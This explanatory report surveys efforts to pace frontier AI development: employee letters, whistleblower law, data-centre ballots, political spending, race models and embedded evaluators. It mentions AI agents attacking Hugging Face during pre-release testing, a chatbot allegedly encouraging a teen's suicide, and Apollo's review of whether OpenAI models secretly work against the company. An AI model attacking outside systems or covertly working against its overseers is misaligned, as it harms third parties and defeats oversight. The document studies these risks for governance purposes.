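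In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, left the company and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing it. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

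In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risks, create an anonymous channel for reporting dangers to the board, regulators and an independent body, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI's retreat on its exit terms was the clearest result of the dispute. It was a small concession, since letting people criticise its products did not oblige the company to slow down.

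Many people who leave one developer join another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (NDTV, *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*), and then joined Anthropic. A move like this can reward a more careful company, but it keeps a skilled researcher in the race.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of rival companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

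They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, or deliberately slowing, automated AI development. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said they didn't want a pause.

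The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The count had reached 1,324 by early August, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it, and later rose to 1,386. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

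The signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry:

- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah
- **OpenAI:** chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen
- **Google DeepMind:** chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and head of AI safety Anca Dragan
- **Meta:** chief scientist Shengjia Zhao
- **Thinking Machines:** chief scientist John Schulman

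Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, also signed. In 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman, then joined the staff in demanding Altman's return.

Most employees did not sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives estimates for the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
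|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google. thezvi also noted that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was absent. The shares look small compared with the 90% or more of OpenAI's staff who signed the 2023 letter. Those employees also threatened to leave, while the 2026 signatories made no threat.

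### What the signatories disagreed about

Seventy people added public comments to the first day's list, and they disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of progress was dangerous yet. A colleague, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, called building smarter-than-human AI without international controls "insane and suicidal". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

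They also disagreed about who should act. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government became involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought voluntary commitments were not enough and called for binding regulation now. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any new powers would not be excessive, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI.

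Employees also differed on China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed to China's stated interest in cooperating on safety. Danny Sawyer, also of Google, thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one during a crisis.

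The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but not that they would agree on when to use it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, criticised the statement's mild wording. He argued that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but defended it as a way to get more people to sign.

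A broad list of signatories makes it harder to assume that everybody at a rival company wants to race, though it can't show that the rival will keep a promise. This matters in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Schulman and Jeff Klingner of Google both hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that people at every company would know that the others also saw a need to coordinate.

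OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI development and offered to help with work led by the US government. Anthropic connected the statement to its own research on recursive self-improvement. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement was therefore partly a company position, which makes it weaker evidence of independent pressure from employees. Still, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, even though senior managers at their companies had signed.

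The endorsements did not commit either company to slowing down. Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold.

### Two departures from Anthropic

Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" while at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on the social network X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. He urged other researchers to consider whether to carry on because "it's happening anyway" or to demand different conditions. He also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities,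 as reported in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Coxon's warning has some credibility because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so in future.

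This lack of specific accusations drew criticism. According to Fortune (2026), the journalist Taylor Lorenz said that Coxon had spread fear without giving examples of negligence that anybody could correct, and the reporter Ian Krietzberg said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company. Krietzberg's description is fair, since Coxon revealed no secret. But the race can be dangerous even if no company breaks a rule, so demanding proof of wrongdoing misses much of Coxon's point.

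People still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon, which Fortune (2026) identifies as a difference from earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed.

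Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In an essay published on 11 September, Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that governments are unlikely to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what companies are doing. Companies that agreed to slow down together would also risk liability under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

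Benton's move to METR avoids part of the replacement dilemma. Anthropic still has to replace a safety researcher, but METR, which is not in the race, can use Benton's knowledge of how a frontier developer works for safety. Coxon's departure, by contrast, took a pretraining researcher out of the race. Its wider effect depends mostly on whether others respond to the appeal, which had more than 115 million views within about a day.

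### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that these laws gave them little protection, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Newer rules in California and a bill in Congress address part of this gap.

| | People covered | Protected disclosures | Main gaps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
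| **California, SB 53** | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Contractors; most other staff; disclosures to the press | In force since January 2026 |
| **European Union** | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that break no EU rule | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
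| **US AI Whistleblower Protection Act** | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities; violations of federal law; failure to respond to specific dangers | Disclosures to the press or public | Pending in November 2026 |

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A covered employee can report such a risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law's whistleblower protections don't cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law does, but only for reports of suspected legal violations.

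The EU protects whistleblowers through its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states put into national law. It covers more kinds of people than SB 53 and sometimes protects public disclosures, such as when danger is imminent or the authorities fail to act on a report. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a warning about an unreleased model may not qualify. Staff in California may also find it hard to rely on European employment protections.

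Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the US bill in May 2025. Under the bill, employees could take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill's main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

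None of these measures would give much protection to an employee who tells the public that the race is too fast. A draft bill in the House of Representatives, released in June 2026, also includes whistleblower protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the bill would override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on the final wording, employees in California could gain federal protection but lose some of the protection SB 53 gives them.

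## Campaigns, scientific communities and the voting public

Campaigners, scientific societies and voters have to influence a developer through things it needs, such as a good reputation, favourable laws, or land and electricity for its data centres, because they cannot threaten to take their skills elsewhere as employees can.

### Scientific self-restraint

The best-known case of scientists slowing their own field comes from genetics. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the biologist Robert Pollack warned that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and how Mertz gave up the experiment.

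Other laboratories soon learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking researchers to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

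About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists attended the conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the danger. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The rules became looser within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

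*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) credits the Asilomar conference's success to scientists raising the alarm themselves and acting before a settled opposition formed. The scientists also had a selfish motive. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying they feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

A commercial AI race lacks several of the conditions that made the geneticists' pause possible. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from a laboratory that broke the rules, but no single funder has that power over frontier developers. The pause also had a clear purpose and a likely end, and microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous organisms. AI developers have no equivalent for superintelligence, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has acknowledged.

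Even in the 1970s, commercial interests weakened the restraint. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in a race to clone the insulin gene. Private companies took no federal grants, so the NIH guidelines did not bind them. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), companies soon accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA use. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes in which people had money at stake.

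*Scientific slop*, a paper on AI in genomics, argues more pessimistically that restraint succeeds only if a substitute for the technology exists, competitors have little incentive to defect, or regulators can control some chokepoint, and that AI meets none of these conditions. This is plausible for AI tools already in wide use but less convincing for frontier training, which needs huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies make.

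AI researchers tried to set a norm of their own in 2017, also at Asilomar. One of the 23 principles from that meeting was that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, interviewed several experts about this principle. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought it would be hard to police, while the philosopher Patrick Lin thought AI researchers first needed a common culture. A norm like this is easy to adopt and can influence researchers who want their colleagues' respect, but it has much less influence on a company that expects to lose its market by waiting. Conn quotes Elon Musk, who founded xAI six years later, as saying that companies "kind of have to race".

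### Letters, protests and lawsuits

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2017 principles, later organised two public appeals for much stronger measures. Protest groups made similar demands.

| | Demand | Support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter, March 2023** | Stop training AI more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; governments should step in if companies refuse | More than 30,000 signatures | No leading developer announced a pause in response |
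| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | Ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | More than 100,000 signatures | Leading developers kept working toward it |
| **PauseAI, founded in 2023** | An international treaty to pause the most powerful AI | Volunteers in several countries | 60 British parliamentarians signed its 2025 letter accusing Google of breaking a safety promise, which Google denied |
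| **Stop AI, founded in 2024** | A permanent ban on AGI | A small group willing to risk arrest | Blockades of OpenAI's offices; arrests |

Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so a long list of names shows little about what the signatories would give up. Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments, but most people who signed the 2023 letter had no frontier model to stop training. Musk signed it in the same month he founded xAI. The letter also gave companies no way to check that their rivals had stopped.

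The 2025 statement set a condition, rather than a deadline, for lifting the ban. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. This mix makes the demand hard to dismiss as partisan. But the statement didn't set out a law, and the signatories might well disagree about one.

Protesting takes more commitment. In September 2025, for example, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Protesters can reach journalists and the companies' staff, but a few dozen people can't do much to interrupt a company's work. Some opponents of AI have turned to violence. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that somebody firebombed Sam Altman's home, and that an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre found bullet holes in his own. Such attacks are likely to discredit peaceful campaigners as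 well.

Dario Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. The attack seems to have influenced him more directly than three years of campaigning, although campaigners may have made the idea of a slowdown more familiar. Campaigners have not persuaded Trump, who rejected Amodei's call because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

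A lawsuit can force a response from a company that ignores letters, but it may take years and cost a lot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, but these did not change how fast it developed new models. People who sue in US federal courts generally have to show a concrete injury to themselves, so a general fear of a future catastrophe is a poor basis for a case.

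### What voters want and what they vote on

Many American voters say they would accept slower AI development. In an October 2026 CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, 52% wanted a pause in developing advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, while 32% wanted development to continue so that the United States would not fall behind China, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Such a pause would apply to every American developer, so the result does not show that voters want any one company to stop alone.

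Voters are more hostile to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In early September, a New York Times and Siena poll asked 1,503 likely voters whether they "support or oppose the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence" in the United States. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed and 34% in favour. CNBC asked roughly half its sample about a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 63% were opposed and 13% in favour.

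Opposition to the buildings was therefore about as high for the country as a whole as for people's own area, which suggests that many opponents don't simply want them built elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the two polls had different samples and perhaps different answer options.

It is harder to tell how many people would change their vote over AI. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. But those voters could still choose a different candidate for other reasons.

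In an NBC exit poll for the 3 November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* also cites an earlier Marquette poll in Wisconsin, in which voters opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The two findings are compatible because voters can consider an issue major and still rank others above it.

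The best evidence of the limit comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A local ballot measure avoids this problem, because people can vote against a data centre without voting against their party.

### The data centre ballots

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres that day, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results:

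| Result | Measures | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved limits or statements of opposition | 27 | 5 full bans, 12 partial bans, 3 six-month pauses, 5 other limits and 2 non-binding votes |
| Voters rejected support for development | 13 | 7 non-binding votes, 4 rezonings and 2 other measures |
| Voters rejected a limit | 1 | Extra review of some industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota |

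Nine of the 41 measures were therefore non-binding, and only five banned data centres outright.

Campaigners can sometimes get a measure onto a local ballot with a few hundred signatures. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, they needed 212 valid signatures and collected 229, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. One campaign group estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide, as Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports. The estimate comes from an interested party, but the results suggest that the industry gained little from its spending in these contests.

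Opponents of data centres talked mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, and fear of an AI race was not their main motive. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked for their reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A company could answer many of the other objections by paying for its own power supply, using less water or building elsewhere, without slowing its research.

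Local restrictions have so far had little effect on total computing power. Before the November votes, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, checked more than 300 local pauses and bans against individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that the firm expected delays to three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Most pauses stop new applications but leave existing permits alone, and companies can sometimes build outside a town's limits. The count omits a temporary halt to permits in Texas, which could have a larger effect.

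Opponents of the pauses argue that data centres will move elsewhere. Two North Carolina legislators, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, predicted that if their state didn't build them, Virginia or another country would. Like the argument that a researcher who resigns will be replaced, this is strong for a single refusal but weakens as refusals add up. As more places refuse, companies have fewer good sites left and have to pay more or wait longer. Microsoft already listed "community opposition" and local moratoriums among its business risks in a 2025 securities filing, according to Fortune (2026).

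State restrictions are harder to avoid than local ones, but governors can block them. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2026) reports that Maine's legislature voted to pause data centre construction until November 2027 and that the governor vetoed the bill. But in November, Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas has about a quarter of the US data centre capacity due by 2030. Judging by the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even a broad limit on computing power might not make the race safer if only a few firms are competing.

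An industry can grow under local rules. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended recombinant DNA research for three months and set up a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board recommended going beyond the NIH guidelines. Scheffler argues that such rules later helped biotechnology companies, because investors knew what a city would allow. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms.

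### Money for candidates

Two political networks tried to influence AI law by supporting candidates for Congress in 2026. Both used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules. Half of the $80 million it had raised at one point came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The contest was therefore partly between two frontier developers and their backers, although the networks also had a real disagreement about policy.

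NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Congressional candidates backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Winners among them** | 41 | 10 |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Its clearest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Public First did help elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major AI laws in California and Colorado.

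Political spending can also provoke a reaction. After the Bores race, Brockman abandoned plans to give another $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Both networks then largely withdrew from the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

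A donation also does not guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Opponents of regulation still have an easier task, because they need to stop a bill at only one stage. Supporters have to get it through both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and past a possible presidential veto.

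### The case for open-weight models

Some opponents of restrictions want anyone to be able to download and run powerful AI models. These are called open-weight models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In July 2026 Microsoft led an open letter defending these models. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while open ones let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards. They also warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

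Advocates of open models have used a similar argument against proposals to slow AI down or regulate it heavily. Written out in full, it is:

- A slowdown would start while a few companies are far ahead.
- Its rules would require costly tests and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.
- The leading companies would also help to write the rules.
- Fewer newcomers would therefore catch up, and a few companies would control the technology.

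Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this charge against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. A related objection is that a pact between leading companies would be a cartel.

The argument is strongest for rules that apply to everybody. If a rule covered only the largest training runs, small developers would escape most of the cost unless they tried to reach the frontier. Many signatories of the 2026 letter also have a commercial interest in open models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people run them on, and Amazon rents out computing power.

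Its supporters and critics worry partly about different dangers. In Gan's main example, a race with fewer labs carries less risk of catastrophe, so a slowdown that kept newcomers out might reduce accidents while leaving the benefits to a few. People who think a catastrophe is likely may accept that trade-off, but those who fear concentrated power more will not.

Open models could make an AI race either more or less dangerous. They help developers who are behind catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, closely matched teams take fewer safety precautions. But open models also give developers less reason to hurry, because arriving first is worth less if customers may soon have a free alternative.

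Anthropic did not sign the letter. It warned in its response that criminals could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than American companies, but said it had never sought a ban on open models. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a slowdown could still cover the training of new models.

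### People without a say

Data centres often harm poorer communities nearby, which have little influence over where companies build. According to Capital B, much of the American opposition to data centres began with Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, which challenged pollution from an xAI facility. Residents near data centres can at least vote in local elections and sue over damage to their health.

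People in countries without frontier developers have fewer options. They can't vote for members of the US Congress or on whether a data centre is built in Ohio, although a loss of control over AI could harm them just as much. Some do work that developers need. In 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi, including some who had labelled data or moderated content for American AI and social media companies, voted to form a union. A union can demand better pay and conditions, but a developer that wants to avoid it can often move the work to another country. Otherwise, people in these countries depend mostly on their governments, which may have little influence over the US or Chinese governments.

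Future generations need somebody to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A similar official in a country with frontier AI developers would probably argue for caution. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, if all future lives count equally, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. A person who is already ill and hopes that AI will help find a cure would weigh such a delay very differently.

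## Independent evaluators and what rivals can see of each other

Voters, campaigners and rival companies know little about the AI models a developer has not yet released. Whether a slowdown lasts can depend on how much rivals know about each other's models. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, each firm holds back partly because the other would notice if it raced, and would then race too. A firm that can hide its progress has less reason to keep a promise to slow down.

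Yet Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information, and only Fudenberg and Koh let competitors respond to what they learn.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of disaster in three situations. For two teams, they produce these results:

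| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability range 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Capability range 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Capability range 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. In the second row, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team always wins, so the danger is high only when both teams are weak.

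When teams know everybody's capability, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, however capable it is. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader chooses 0.6. This is why openness is safer than private knowledge in the third row but not in the second.

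*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Higher performance, defined as capability minus safety, now raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. Decisiveness, m, measures how much a small lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, and 99% of the time if m is 50.

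In one example, letting states know each other's capability as well as their own raises the risk if m is above 6 and lowers it if m is below 6. Some states discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less, while others discover that they are close and take less care over safety. The first effect outweighs the second unless small leads usually decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and quickly built up its own missile force. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. The case shows the danger of a boast that nobody can check, but it is poor evidence that better information calms a race, because by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles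 even though it had known since 1961 that it was ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. Much of frontier AI development consists of such improvements, so publishing exactly how close two developers are could do harm.

### Knowing whether a rival has sped up

The competitors in both models choose their safety level once. They can use information to judge how much a shortcut would help, but they can't watch what a rival does next and react to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms start out even and can react to each other's moves, and each needs to know whether the other is still pacing.

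In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the new AI model. A firm can therefore race while its rival keeps pacing. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half the racing speed, as in the earlier example, the cheating firm gains half a unit of capability before its rival finds out. The rival then races too but never closes the gap.

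How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard rate above the safety threshold. With the other numbers from that example, the limits are:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.10** | Pacing fails at any lag |
| **0.11** | About 5 months |
| **0.12** | About 11 months |
| **0.15** | About 2.4 years |
| **0.20** | About 5.9 years |
| **0.25 or more** | Any lag |

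Better information therefore helps most when the danger is just great enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the danger is much greater, a firm has little to gain from cheating because the race that follows would probably end in disaster. But real firms don't know the hazard rate, and a firm that underestimates it will be more tempted to cheat than the table shows.

The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. This is too optimistic, because the attack on Hugging Face began during pre-release testing. If hidden systems are dangerous, a developer has less reason to cheat, but if it does, its rivals share a danger they can't see.

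### Safety practice and capability

A company's safety practice includes how it tests and monitors its models and how it responds to incidents. Evidence that a rival takes these precautions can reassure a company without revealing how close the two are in capability. It can also encourage the company to be careful too, as the race experiment described earlier suggests.

A pacing agreement requires some information about capability too, because a firm's speed is the rate at which its capability grows. An outside evaluator could examine a firm's progress in confidence and announce only whether it has stayed within an agreed limit. Rivals would learn enough to respond, but not the size of any lead. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreements, harder to build.

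Rivals would have to believe the evaluator's announcement without seeing the evidence. They have good reason to believe it only if the evaluator sees enough of the company and is free to displease it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's staff and systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation and made it the first step of a plan for slowing AI development. The evaluators' job is to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

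METR sent the first such team to Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

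Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic may also share details of the architecture if there is a strong reason to. The six evaluators can't share what they learn with other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

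METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can remove material in a few narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. The public and Anthropic's rivals therefore learn the findings at the same time. But Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and a rival would want those details to judge how fast Anthropic is moving.

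Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker rights than it gives METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also planned a middle tier, in which evaluators would receive more information than SecureBio and have the same freedom to publish as METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

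Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, TheZvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

Apollo's six-person team will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. It will examine four claims:

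- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said the company had skipped a test, for example, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it, and Apollo could then report the refusal but perhaps not the skipped test.

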